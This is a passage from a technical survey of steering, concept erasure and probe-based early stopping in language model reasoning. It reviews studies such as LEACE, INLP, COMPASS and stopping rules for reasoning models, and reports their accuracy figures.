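The adapter compresses the 4,096 entries of h to 64 numbers, applies a nonlinear function and expands the result to full size. It was trained to move overthinking states towards the mean correct state, with a penalty for large changes to states that were already correct. The adapter corrected 140 answers and spoiled 104, raising accuracy from 66.8% to 69.7% (p = 0.025). Liu concludes that a nonlinear method can partly avoid the directions that the model needs. The evidence for this is tentative, because the best linear configuration gained 1.8 points and the tests are too weak to distinguish that from the adapter's 2.8. The adapter also halved the distance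 between the overthinking states and the mean correct state, which is a large movement for such a small improvement in the answers.

Liu also tried a gate, using a probe to estimate at every token the probability that the response would be correct and steering only when that probability was low. On 300 questions, constant steering lowered accuracy from 60.0% to 52.0%. Four gated versions changed it by between −3.0 and +2.7 points, none of them significantly. The gate mostly limited the damage by steering less often. The probe was also poorly suited to gating. Liu had trained it on the final tokens of finished responses, and in the middle of a response it predicted a wrong answer at 93% of tokens.

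The correctness probe was more useful when Liu only read its score, without changing the hidden states. Its AUROC on the test questions was 0.610, compared with 0.569 for the best measure based on the model's own token probabilities. If the model declined to answer the 40% of questions with the lowest scores, its accuracy on the rest was 72.3%, a gain of 5.5 points. The probe did much better on held-out responses to the training questions, with an AUROC of 0.716, but the test questions were new and the model also answered them with less random sampling. Asking the model to state its confidence gave a slightly higher AUROC of 0.635, but the changed prompt lowered the model's accuracy by 5.7 points.

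The same score can also be used to choose among several answers. Liu had the model answer each question ten times and kept the highest-scoring answer, which gave 70.7% accuracy. Taking the most common of the ten answers, which needs no probe, gave 72.7%. With three answers per question, choosing by probe score gave 70.6% and choosing the most common answer gave 69.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both methods improved accuracy more than steering did, but they required the model to write several answers instead of one.

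### A separate direction for each question

Mehrafarin and Konstas obtained far larger gains with directions that differ from question to question. They built each direction from the hidden states of the question's own chain of thought, which they had labelled "recovering" or "failed" by copying them into a direct-answer run. Let c⁺ be the mean of the question's recovering states and c⁻ the mean of its failed states. The direction for that question is

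d = c⁺ − 0.5c⁻

The two means point in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.89 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.94 on Qwen 2.5 7B. Subtracting half of c⁻ keeps d close to the recovering mean while moving it away from the failed mean.

To intervene, they rotate the last hidden state of the direct prompt at one late layer until it points along d:

h′ = ‖h‖ · d / ‖d‖

This rotation changes the state much more drastically than adding a vector does, since it keeps only the original state's length. The rotation happens once, before the model writes its first token. Rotating the state at every token towards the recovering mean reduced accuracy to 6% on both models.

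The table gives the mean accuracy over 25 tasks in arithmetic, logic, language and other kinds of reasoning.

| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt, no rotation | 46% | 52% |
| Chain-of-thought prompt, no rotation | 69% | 77% |
| Rotation towards c⁺ | 80% | 82% |
| Rotation towards d | 85% | 86% |
| Rotation towards c⁻ | 9% | 16% |
| Rotation towards the average d of the task | 46% | 50% |

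When each question had its own direction, the models answered more accurately than with a chain of thought. They wrote 19 tokens on average, compared with 197 for Llama's chains of thought and 245 for Qwen's. On arithmetic questions, they wrote out short calculations. In one question, Leila has $100 and Ali has $21 more than half of that. Llama's direct answer was 121, but after the rotation it added 21 and 50 and answered 71.

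However, the directions depend on knowing the answer in advance. Mehrafarin and Konstas label a state as recovering only if the resulting answer matches the answer key. Llama's chains contain an average of 185 states per question, so the procedure makes about 185 attempts at each question and uses the key to select the successful ones. At least one attempt succeeded on 96% of the questions. A single chain of thought does not benefit from this selection. In Liu's study, using the key to pick a correct answer from ten ordinary attempts would have given an accuracy of 94.2%.

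On some tasks, the direction may contain little more than the answer. In Boolean Expressions, the model has to say whether a logical expression is true or false. Llama scored 100% after rotation towards d and 7% after rotation towards the failed mean. A state with no information about the answer should lead to about 50% accuracy, so the failed mean pointed to the wrong answer, unless many of the runs behind the 7% score gave no readable answer. Copying an answer is a less convincing explanation for the arithmetic results, because the model still had to write out the calculation.

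The result shows that a suitable direction exists for most questions, and that changing one hidden state is enough to produce a correct answer. It doesn't provide a way to answer new questions. It also doesn't save tokens in practice, because finding the direction requires the full chain of thought and a separate run for each hidden state in that chain.

Averaging the directions over a task removes most of the benefit, even though Mehrafarin and Konstas tested each average on the same questions they had used to build it. The effect varied widely between tasks. On Llama, the average direction raised accuracy from 9% to 32% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 0% to 48% on multistep arithmetic. It lowered accuracy from 64% to 45% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, and from 71% to 42% on a task about humorous misspellings of names.

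The probes carried over between tasks much better than the directions did. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained probes to separate recovering from failed states on one task, then tested them on another. The probes beat chance in 587 of 600 task pairs on each model, so recovering states have something in common across tasks. The mean AUROC was 0.66 on Llama and 0.63 on Qwen, compared with 0.84 and 0.80 within a single task. Probes did better when both tasks used the same type of reasoning. But when the researchers applied each task's average direction to the other tasks on Qwen, accuracy fell below that of the direct prompt in 465 of the 600 pairs, by 18 points on average.

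### Fixed vectors that make the model work out the answer

The gains on arithmetic suggest that a fixed vector can help when a model would otherwise answer too quickly. Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) reported a large effect of this kind in *COMPASS*. They told three models to answer mathematics questions directly and recorded the output of every attention head at the end of the prompt. They computed each head's vector as the difference in mean output between questions the model answered correctly and those it answered incorrectly. They then steered the eight heads in the last layers whose vectors most favoured the first tokens of correct answers over those of incorrect ones. Steering in these layers acts almost directly on the choice of the next token.

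Steering raised accuracy on GSM8K from 66.8% to 83.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 76.2% to 89.8% for Qwen3-4B and from 49.4% to 88.0% for Gemma 4 12B. The vector represents correctness only indirectly. Correct answers had often started with "To", as in "To find the total", and wrong ones with a dollar sign. With steering, the model started with "To" more often and then wrote a short derivation. One problem was to find the total milk from 30 sheep when half give 1 kilogram each and the other half give 2. Llama's direct answer was 15, the amount for the first half alone, while the steered model added both halves and got 45.

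Asking for a chain of thought gave accuracies of 83.4%, 92.3% and 96.1% on the same problems. So steering mostly restored an ability that the instruction to answer directly had suppressed, though with fewer tokens than a full chain of thought.

Dutta and colleagues also tested a version of inference-time intervention that steers along probe weights, at the heads where the probes are most accurate. It lowered accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. On the harder problems of MATH-500, Qwen3-4B fell from 55.2% to 30.6%. This comparison changes both the heads and the direction, so it doesn't show which change caused the losses. In a better-controlled test on Llama, they kept the difference-in-means direction and chose eight heads at random from the same layer. Accuracy was 41.1%, compared with 45.0% for the selected heads and 40.8% without steering. So choosing heads by their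 effect on the output seems to matter as much as choosing the right direction.

Fixed vectors trained on the model's own solutions also raise accuracy. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) froze the model's weights and trained only a vector, using reinforcement learning. The model writes whole solutions, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Unlike the training of the optimised vector in ChainSearch, this training could account for the vector's effects on the written steps. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer closed more than half of the accuracy gap between the base model and a fully trained one, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

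This vector also worked largely by making the model start with "To". When Sinii and colleagues added that word to the end of each prompt without steering, the model's accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. The vector for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct favoured "Step" as the opening, and the effect was weaker. Vectors at some earlier layers raised accuracy more, but how they work is less clear. The vector at the second-to-last layer also favoured words such as "calculations" over words such as "solution", which may keep the model from finishing too early.

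These successes help explain the failures. A vector that makes a model show its work had little to add to the ChainSearch model, which always writes out its search, or to Liu's setup, where the prompt already asked for step-by-step reasoning. The models still had to choose the right step or answer, and that choice differs from question to question.

A yes-or-no question shows the difficulty. Let s be the score of "yes" minus the score of "no", and let g be the gradient of s with respect to the hidden state. Adding a small vector v to the hidden state changes s by about g·v. If g is similar for all questions, the same v pushes every answer towards either "yes" or "no", which corrects some answers and makes others wrong, much as Liu's steering favoured one option. To help on every question, g·v would have to be positive when the correct answer is "yes" and negative when it is "no".

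The later layers could change the sign by responding differently to the same vector, but their response would have to depend on the correct answer. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, the response varied between questions, but it followed the answer the model already preferred. Otherwise the vector itself has to change, which requires a way to find the right change for each question. Mehrafarin and Konstas used the answer key for this. They also trained a model to predict each question's direction from the direct prompt alone, but accuracy with the predicted directions stayed at the level of the direct prompt.

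## Erasing what a probe can read

Another way to test whether a model uses a concept is to erase it from the hidden states and see what the model can no longer do. Unlike steering, concept erasure doesn't require choosing the right sign and strength. If a reasoning model backtracked as often as before after losing every linear cue for upcoming doubt, those cues could not have been driving the backtracking.

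This inference requires an edit that removes all of the concept and nothing else. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) call these two requirements completeness and selectivity. They tested editing methods on BERT, a 2018 model that fills in masked words, by changing its representation of whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural. Every method showed a tradeoff between completeness and selectivity. Methods that removed the information were also less reliable than methods that switched it between singular and plural.

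### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The researcher trains a linear probe and deletes each state's component along its weights w:

h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

w·h′ is zero for every state, so this probe can no longer separate the classes. A new probe trained on the edited states often can, so the researcher projects out that probe's weights too. The researcher repeats this until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common class.

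Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to remove gender from word vectors, the fixed lists of numbers that represented words in older language software. At first, a linear classifier perfectly separated words associated with men from words associated with women. After 35 rounds of INLP, the linear classifier's accuracy was 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%, because INLP removes only what a linear classifier can read.

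In newer models, a concept can stay readable even after many rounds of INLP. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) applies INLP to the correctness of a model's answers. In three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, probes for correctness had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.94 before erasure and still had 0.72 to 0.75 after 32 rounds. RLACE, which optimises the projection against the best possible probe, brought the AUROC down to chance by removing a single direction. The probes' weights were therefore a poor way to find that direction.

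### Why removing the probe's weights is not enough

In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues proved that a linear probe can beat a constant guess if and only if the class means differ. A linear probe's average output over the states in a class equals its output on that class's mean state. If the means are equal, the average output is therefore the same for every class. The usual training losses are convex, so replacing the probe's outputs with that average never raises the expected loss, and no linear probe beats a constant guess. If the means differ, starting from the constant guess and moving the probe's weights slightly towards the difference in means, Δ, lowers the loss.

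(The guarantee concerns loss rather than accuracy. If the classes have lopsided shapes, a threshold along some direction can still sort more than half of the states correctly, even with equal means.)

An eraser therefore has to close the gap between the means. Projecting out w changes this gap from Δ to

Δ′ = Δ − (w·Δ / ‖w‖²) w

which is zero only if w and Δ lie on the same line. Probe weights point along Σ⁻¹Δ, where Σ is the covariance within a class, so this is rarely the case. Projecting out Δ itself always closes the gap.

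In the earlier two-feature example, where the length of the chain of thought affects both features, Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, −0.9), so

Δ′ = (1, 0) − (1, −0.9)/1.81 ≈ (0.45, 0.50)

About two thirds of the original gap remains, and a new probe can classify 60% of the states correctly. A second round of INLP lowers the probe's accuracy to 50%, but only by deleting the one remaining direction. This makes all the states identical, so the information about length is lost too.

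The LEACE formula closes the gap with the smallest average change. For a yes-or-no concept it simplifies to

h′ = h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·Δ)] Δ

where μ is the mean of all states and w = Σ⁻¹Δ. The filter w measures how much to subtract, and the pattern Δ gives the direction to subtract it in. In the example, this replaces the first feature with 0.9 times the second, which is the best linear guess at its value from length alone.

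The table compares the edits, assuming equally common Gaussian classes and features x₁ and x₂ that each average zero.

| Edit | Edited state | Best linear accuracy | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (x₁, x₂) | 87% | 0 |
| Project out w once | (0.45x₁ + 0.50x₂, 0.50x₁ + 0.55x₂) | 60% | 0.24 |
| Two rounds of INLP | (0, 0) | 50% | 2.25 |
| Project out Δ | (0, x₂) | 50% | 1.25 |
| LEACE | (0.9x₂, x₂) | 50% | 0.44 |

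### Amnesic probing and its collateral damage

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used INLP to find out which grammatical information BERT needs to predict words. Its results are now mainly of historical interest, but later studies kept the control it introduced, which is to remove as many random directions as INLP removes.

To erase each word's grammatical role, such as subject or object, INLP removed 738 directions from states with 768 entries. Word-prediction accuracy fell from 94.1% to 7.1%, but removing 738 random directions also lowered it to 12.3%, so most of the drop could be explained by the number of directions removed. There was stronger evidence that the model uses coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, because erasing them lowered accuracy to 61.9%, compared with 89.7% for random removal. A probe for the beginnings of phrases was right 85% of the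 time, against 59% for guessing the most common label, yet erasing this information did not reduce word-prediction accuracy. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of erasure on word prediction.

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) helps explain why INLP does so much damage. It proves that a probe can give weight to features that are only correlated with a concept, even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. In the paper's example, a probe for gender also puts weight on a feature for profession. Projecting out the probe's weights mixes the two features, so a profession classifier that ignored gender before the edit depends on gender afterward. A drop in accuracy after INLP can therefore come from this mixing, even if the model never used the erased concept.

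*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) proposed mean projection, which projects out the difference in class means. On word vectors, one such projection removed gender about as well as 10 to 15 rounds of INLP. The word vectors agreed better with human judgments of similarity after INLP, but adding random projections after mean projection produced the same improvement, so it had nothing to do with gender.

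Belrose and colleagues repeated amnesic probing on BERT with 18 part-of-speech tags, editing one layer at a time. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, nearly half of each state, yet a classifier could still predict the tags better than guessing the most common one would. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP did the most damage at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11, so the choice of erasure method changed where the model appeared to use part of speech. The change in behaviour after INLP can't be attributed to part of speech, because the edit removed too much else and did not fully remove the tags.

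In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) ran the full procedure with all three methods. Without any edit, BERT predicted 94.1% of words correctly. The table gives its accuracy after each removal.

| Information removed | Method | Projections | Accuracy after removal | Accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
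| Grammatical role | INLP | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Grammatical role | Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Grammatical role | LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Fine part of speech | INLP | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Fine part of speech | Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Fine part of speech | LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Coarse part of speech | INLP | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% |
| Coarse part of speech | Mean projection | 12 | 86.9% | 94.1% |
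| Coarse part of speech | LEACE | 12 | 90.2% | 94.0% |

For two of the three properties, INLP did less damage than random removal, so its results don't show whether BERT uses those properties. With mean projection and LEACE, random removal lowered performance by less than half a point, while removing the grammatical information lowered it by between 4 and 29 points. BERT does use this information, but far less than the original INLP figures suggested.

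LEACE always harmed performance less than mean projection did, although new probes did about equally badly after both, so some of the loss under mean projection is probably still collateral damage. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its later layers. Accuracy recovered to almost 97% after mean projection and LEACE for all three properties, but only to 87% after INLP had removed grammatical roles. This check can understate the collateral damage from every method, because retraining can repair that damage too.

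### Later layers can restore an erased concept

A model that works normally after a concept is erased at one layer may still depend on that concept, because later layers can make it linearly readable again. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to erase a measure of how far an object extends in space. After one more attention step, a linear probe could read the measure almost as well as it could before the erasure.

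Fel and colleagues found a mechanism for this in an image model trained with LEACE active at its ninth layer. At that layer, a newly trained linear probe for the image's background had an AUROC of only 0.59, but a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. Fel and colleagues explain that LEACE equalises the class means but not the class covariances. Later layers can compute products of features, which turn a difference in covariance back into a difference in means. In this model, linear probes recovered within two layers. Unlike a frozen language model, however, the image model could adapt to the eraser during training.

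Belrose and colleagues therefore also erased part of speech at every layer of several language models from 2023. Each erasure changes the states that reach the next layer, so they fitted the erasers in order, from the first layer to the last. They measured prediction error in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. LEACE raised the error for LLaMA-30B from 0.62 to 1.96, while random erasure left it at 0.62. For Pythia-12B, LEACE raised it from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 a model would get from word frequencies alone. A cruder eraser, which for yes-or-no concepts is the same as mean projection, raised the error to 3.16 for LLaMA-30B and 4.69 for Pythia-12B. These models clearly depend on linear information about part of speech, but the measured dependence varies greatly with the eraser, and even the LEACE figures may partly reflect damage to other information.

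### Erasure in more recent language models

LEACE's guarantee holds for the class means and covariances used to fit it, and small samples give poor estimates of both. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, tested erasure on two Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B, for seven behaviours such as sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user). They fitted each eraser on 120 examples, then trained and tested new probes on other examples. LEACE reduced the new probes' average AUROC from 0.928 to 0.730, compared with 0.752 after INLP had removed 20 directions and 0.927 after random removal. LEACE achieved the largest reduction with a single direction, but the probes still detected the behaviours well above chance. Razdan and Balamurugan did not generate text after erasure, so the effect on the models' behaviour is unknown.

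Two other studies did look at the model's answers, but they only projected out a probe's direction, which the calculation above shows is not full erasure. In the Gemma-2-9B experiment with false answers, Tiwari and colleagues removed the whole truth-probe direction at one layer, which flipped 18.1% of the answers. Removing 16 random features flipped only 0.7%, so the model used something along that direction.

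*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports the opposite outcome for Minerva-7B. On 25 prompts where the model suppressed the correct answer, deleting the direction of a falsehood probe across a band of layers restored none of the correct answers. Deleting a direction associated with the false answer's token restored 11. The probe had worked best at a layer before this band, which may partly explain why deleting its direction failed.

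An eraser built from a probe removes only what the probe can read. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) applies LEACE to two models that answer questions about speech. In Qwen2-Audio, erasing the information that a probe used to transcribe the words reduced accuracy to 0.0% on four of five tasks. In Ultravox, the same kind of probe could hardly read the words at an early layer, so erasing what it found could not show whether the model relied on them. Erasing random directions also reduced accuracy on the emotion-recognition task in both models, so a drop on that task is weak evidence about any concept.

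### What erasure shows about reasoning

Erasure can improve reasoning when the removed information interferes with it. In *When Less Language is More*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) removed language-specific components from the hidden states of ten open models as they solved problems in 11 languages. Reasoning improved consistently, but the last layers had to keep these components for the models to continue writing in the right language. The method works because the solution to a mathematics problem doesn't depend on the language used, so the same edit suits every question.

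*LIBERTy* (2026) uses LEACE only for medical symptoms, because erasure needs a value that means "absent" and a symptom can be absent. Correctness has no such neutral value, since an answer is either right or wrong. Erasing a correctness direction gives right and wrong states the same mean, so on average it moves wrong states towards right ones, but also right states towards wrong ones. Liu's erasure of the overthinking direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, which showed that the direction mattered, but not what value it should take on a given question. Correcting only the wrong states would require knowing which ones they are, which a probe's score can at least estimate.

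## Acting on a probe's score without altering the model's states

Knowing which answers are probably wrong is useful even if no edit reliably corrects them. When a probe is only read, a false alarm leads to an early stop, an unnecessary retry or a withheld answer, but it doesn't alter the computation up to that point. However, a probe used this way can only make better use of answers the model can already produce.

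### Stopping at an intermediate answer

Zhang and colleagues built a stopping rule of this kind for reasoning models, mainly distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. It works as follows.

1. They split each chain of thought into paragraphs and start a new chunk wherever a paragraph contains a phrase such as "wait", "double-check" or "alternatively".
2. Gemini 2.0 Flash labels the answer in each chunk as correct or incorrect. Chunks without an answer join the nearest chunk that has one.
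3. They train a probe on the last layer's hidden states at the ends of the chunks, using at most 1,000 problems per dataset. Their search over settings chose a purely linear probe in 15 of 24 combinations of model and dataset.
4. On a new problem, they compute the score at the end of each chunk. The first answer whose score passes a threshold becomes the final answer.

Zhang and colleagues check the calibration that such a threshold requires by grouping answers by score and comparing each group's average score with its share of correct answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two, weighted by group size. When they trained and tested a probe on the same dataset, the ECE was usually small, but it ranged from 0.01 to 0.14, so it was not always below 0.1 as they state.

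The table shows how well the probes for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model transferred between datasets. GSM8K, MATH and AIME are mathematics datasets of increasing difficulty, and KnowLogic contains logic puzzles. Each cell gives the AUROC, then the ECE.

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 / 0.05 | 0.80 / 0.08 | 0.69 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.10 |
| MATH | 0.83 / 0.04 | 0.84 / 0.03 | 0.76 / 0.28 | 0.63 / 0.08 |
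| KnowLogic | 0.77 / 0.17 | 0.74 / 0.19 | 0.81 / 0.31 | 0.67 / 0.07 |

On AIME, the probe trained on MATH ranked answers nearly as well as a probe trained on AIME, which had an AUROC of 0.80, but its calibration was much worse. A likely reason is that 77% of the intermediate answers in the MATH training data were correct, compared with 35% in the AIME data. A probe trained on mostly correct answers would score AIME answers too high, and a threshold chosen on MATH would then accept too many wrong answers.

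Zhang and colleagues tested early stopping on MATH with the same Llama model. With a threshold of 0.85, the model used 24% fewer tokens and answered 88.2% of the problems correctly, compared with 88.6% for full reasoning. A threshold of 0.9 saved 19% and left accuracy unchanged. Stopping every chain after the same number of intermediate answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, while the probe reached 87.4% with a similar number of tokens.

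The probes' reported calibration does not cover the longest chains, where stopping early would save the most tokens. Before training and evaluating the probes, Zhang and colleagues discarded every response longer than 30,000 tokens. This removed only nine of the 500 MATH test problems for the Llama model, but five of the 30 AIME problems for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

### What a wrong stop costs

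Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, and its first intermediate answer is correct on 700 of them. A probe stops the reasoning at 80% of the correct answers and 5% of the wrong ones, or 560 correct answers and 15 wrong ones. About 97% of the answers it stops at are therefore correct. If further reasoning would have corrected five of the 15 wrong answers, stopping early lowers accuracy by 0.5 points. The other ten would have stayed wrong, so stopping at them saves tokens without lowering accuracy.

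With the same error rates, the probe does more harm on harder questions. If only 300 first answers are correct, it makes 240 correct stops and 35 wrong ones. If the model would again have corrected a third of the wrong ones, accuracy falls by 1.2 points, and fewer than half as many questions benefit from a correct stop. The model may also correct itself more often on hard problems. *TERMINATOR* (2026), which trains a classifier to find where the final answer first appears, acknowledges this risk. Its training labels always mark that point as the best place to stop, so the classifier never learns when later reasoning is useful.

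Dong, Qin and Shah (*When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, 2026) measure the harm of early stopping as the share of all questions that the model gets right with full reasoning but wrong when stopped early. This "lost-correct risk" is 0.5% in the first example. They train their main stopping rule to predict these losses rather than whether the current answer is correct, because stopping at a wrong answer does no harm if the model would never have fixed it.

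Early stopping can also preserve correct answers that the model would later have abandoned. In *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) forced models to answer at several points in the same chain of reasoning. After a correct early answer, later attempts by gpt-oss-20b failed in 1.4% of cases on GSM8K, 3.6% on MATH-500 and 13.3% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Some of these reversals are random because the software samples each answer, but a separate test with random stopping points produced more reversals than sampling noise would predict. In the first example, if further reasoning would have spoiled 1% of the 560 correct answers, stopping would preserve about six of them and offset the five it lost.

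Many methods force a stop by inserting the marker that normally closes the reasoning. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, found that the model sometimes continues to reason in its answer, which uses up some of the tokens the stop should have saved. Nguyen and colleagues found the same, and also that some correct answers after an early stop had weaker support in the remaining reasoning.

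### Probes and simpler stopping rules

Almost any stopping rule saves tokens compared with full reasoning. Dong and colleagues therefore use a stricter baseline that gives every question the same token budget. They chose each rule's settings so that it would lose at most 5% of the questions. The table gives the share of tokens saved with Qwen3-8B. The rule in the last row repeatedly prompts the model for a provisional answer and uses features of these answers, such as their probabilities.

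| Stopping rule | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro (exam questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Same budget for every question | 13.7% | 31.1% |
| Linear probe on hidden states | 14.1% | 18.9% |
| Classifier on provisional answers | 25.2% | 26.0% |

The probe was no better than a fixed budget on one task and clearly worse on the other. It was a weak classifier, with an AUROC of 0.69 on MATH-500 and 0.73 on MMLU-Pro. Dong and colleagues tested only one linear probe on one model, and they acknowledge that a stronger probe might do better.

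Other comparisons favour probes. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), cutting every chain of thought at a fixed percentage of its length lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 80% to as little as 57%, while stopping based on a probe's score preserved most of the accuracy. *Reasoning Theater*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that probes saved up to 68% of tokens with minimal loss of accuracy, though the amount of unnecessary reasoning varied with the difficulty of the task.

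The broadest comparison gave much worse results. Nguyen and colleagues ran ten methods for stopping reasoning early on the same stored reasoning chains from five models. On mathematics and science questions, gpt-oss-20b was right 82.4% of the time with full reasoning and 38.1% with none. With the two methods that use hidden states, its accuracy was 66.1% (Thought Calibration, which uses probes) and 45.0% (TERMINATOR). With PUMA and DEER, which use the model's provisional answers, it was 79.9% and 77.3%. Nguyen and colleagues retrained the two hidden-state methods only on competition mathematics, so part of the loss may come from poor transfer to science and general exam questions.

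### What the probe reads

A probe could predict success by recognising hard questions, or by using cues that are also visible in the text. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin tested both explanations on Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. Kirin gave it synthetic logic questions and averaged its hidden states over the question and the first 48 tokens of each response, excluding responses that had already stated an answer by then. A probe on these states predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758. Predicting from the probabilities of those 48 tokens gave an AUROC of only 0.515.

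However, text classifiers also did well. One based on word frequencies reached 0.641 with the same question and tokens. DeBERTa, a small language model that Kirin fine-tuned for the task, reached 0.770, slightly more than the probe. (DeBERTa's result was less stable, and fell to 0.523 when Kirin labelled each response by the first final answer it gave instead of the last.)

Difficulty also explained much of the probe's success. On a second set of 1,164 questions, token probabilities combined with simple facts about the question, such as the number of rules, gave an AUROC of 0.681, while the hidden states alone gave 0.683. Combining all of these gave 0.734, but the 95% interval for the gain from adding the hidden states ran from −0.006 to 0.109, so they may have added nothing.

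Kirin compared correct and incorrect answers to the same question to rule out difficulty as the explanation. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, so it can detect more than difficulty, but the word-frequency classifier did so in 75%. In most pairs, the wrong answer came earlier in the response than the correct one did. In a larger set of pairs, the probe was right 76% of the time when the wrong answer came earlier and 52% of the time otherwise. It may therefore have detected signs that the model was about to answer too soon. On GSM8K, the probe was right in only 53% of pairs, which is consistent with chance.

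Problem difficulty also confounds the earliest predictions of success. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, trained linear probes on Qwen3-8B's responses to 1,500 MATH problems and reached an AUROC of 0.84 after four tokens of reasoning. The model solved 85.1% of the easy half and 32.1% of the hard half, so knowing only which half a problem came from would give an AUROC of about 0.77. Within the halves, the probe's AUROC was 0.77 on easy problems and 0.72 on hard ones, so it detected more than this split, although difficulty still varies within each half. David also capped responses at 512 tokens, and 566 of them reached the cap, so the probe may partly have predicted whether the model would finish within the limit.

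### Locating the step where reasoning fails

If a probe could find the step where a chain of reasoning goes wrong, the software could restart just before that step instead of from the beginning. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, using hard mathematics problems and the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. They took chains that ended in a wrong answer, restarted the model several times from many points in each, and counted how often it reached the right answer. In the largest group of chains, the model had almost no chance of success even from the start. In another group, it lost its chance at a particular step, and in the rest it could still have succeeded from every point tested.

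The first probe, a small transformer that reads the hidden states of each step in turn, predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier using eleven features of the text, such as the frequency of backtracking sentences, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The probe was well calibrated overall even though it missed many errors, because most chains in the test were correct and the wrong ones had little effect on the average. With a cutoff of 0.5, it accepted 47% of the 8-billion-parameter model's wrong chains that could still have succeeded, and 81% of those that a particular step had ruined. A high score is therefore weak evidence that no step has ruined the chain.

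Finding the step where a chain fails was harder. Subhnil and colleagues trained another probe to do this and compared it with a rule that ignores the hidden states and always picks a step at the same fraction of the chain's length. The rule works fairly well because failures typically occur 70% to 75% of the way through. On 2,289 held-out chains from the smaller model, the probe did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs. Averaging five probes beat the rule under one of two training settings, so the hidden states may contain some information about where the failure occurs.

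The labels may also have been too noisy to show a better result, because they were based on only 4 to 16 restarts at each point. For about half of the chains, the hidden state stored for the final step came from an earlier step.

Restarts can locate the failing step without a probe. A search based on them came within two steps of it in 80.4% of chains, examining an average of 6.6 points per chain. Each point requires at least four new continuations. The 80.4% figure overstates the search's accuracy because the same restarts also defined the correct location.

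### Retrying, withholding and choosing answers

A retry does harm if the software replaces a good answer with a worse one. Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026), in *What Am I Missing?*, had a model ask a question about its own partial solution and used a probe to predict whether it would succeed. In their adaptive version, a separate model first scored the reasoning steps to select weak ones, and a low probe score then triggered the retry. Usually a second copy of the same model answered the question, and the first copy rewrote the step.

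Without the retry, 277 of the 539 selected cases would have been wrong and 262 right. Accuracy rose by 19.3 points on the 28 problems the model had consistently got wrong, but fell by 13.8 points on the 135 it had consistently got right. Over all 539 cases, accuracy rose by only 0.22 points. The probe and the scoring model found many of the errors, but the model was about as likely to make a correct solution wrong as to fix a wrong one.

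Withholding doubtful answers avoids this problem, and it raised the accuracy of the remaining answers in Liu's medical experiments. On Kirin's logic questions, when the model answered only the 70% with the highest probe scores, 92.6% of its answers were correct, compared with 88.4% when Kirin ranked them by length and token probability alone. However, the probe read all the reasoning before the final-answer line, and that reasoning often already contained the conclusion. Probes can also raise many false alarms on unfamiliar questions. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a probe that ends the reasoning when a question seems to have no proper answer. It also ended the reasoning on many valid questions when they differed substantially from those used to set its threshold.

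A probe that chooses among several answers often has little advantage over simpler methods. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a probe on Qwen3-14B had a calibration error of 0.015 on trivia questions, compared with 0.178 for the model's stated confidence. Yet choosing the answer with the highest probe score was about as accurate as taking the most common answer. In Kirin's experiment, the probe chose correctly for 34 of 39 questions that had both correct and incorrect answers, and a selector based on length and formatting chose correctly for 35, though neither method can help when every answer is wrong.

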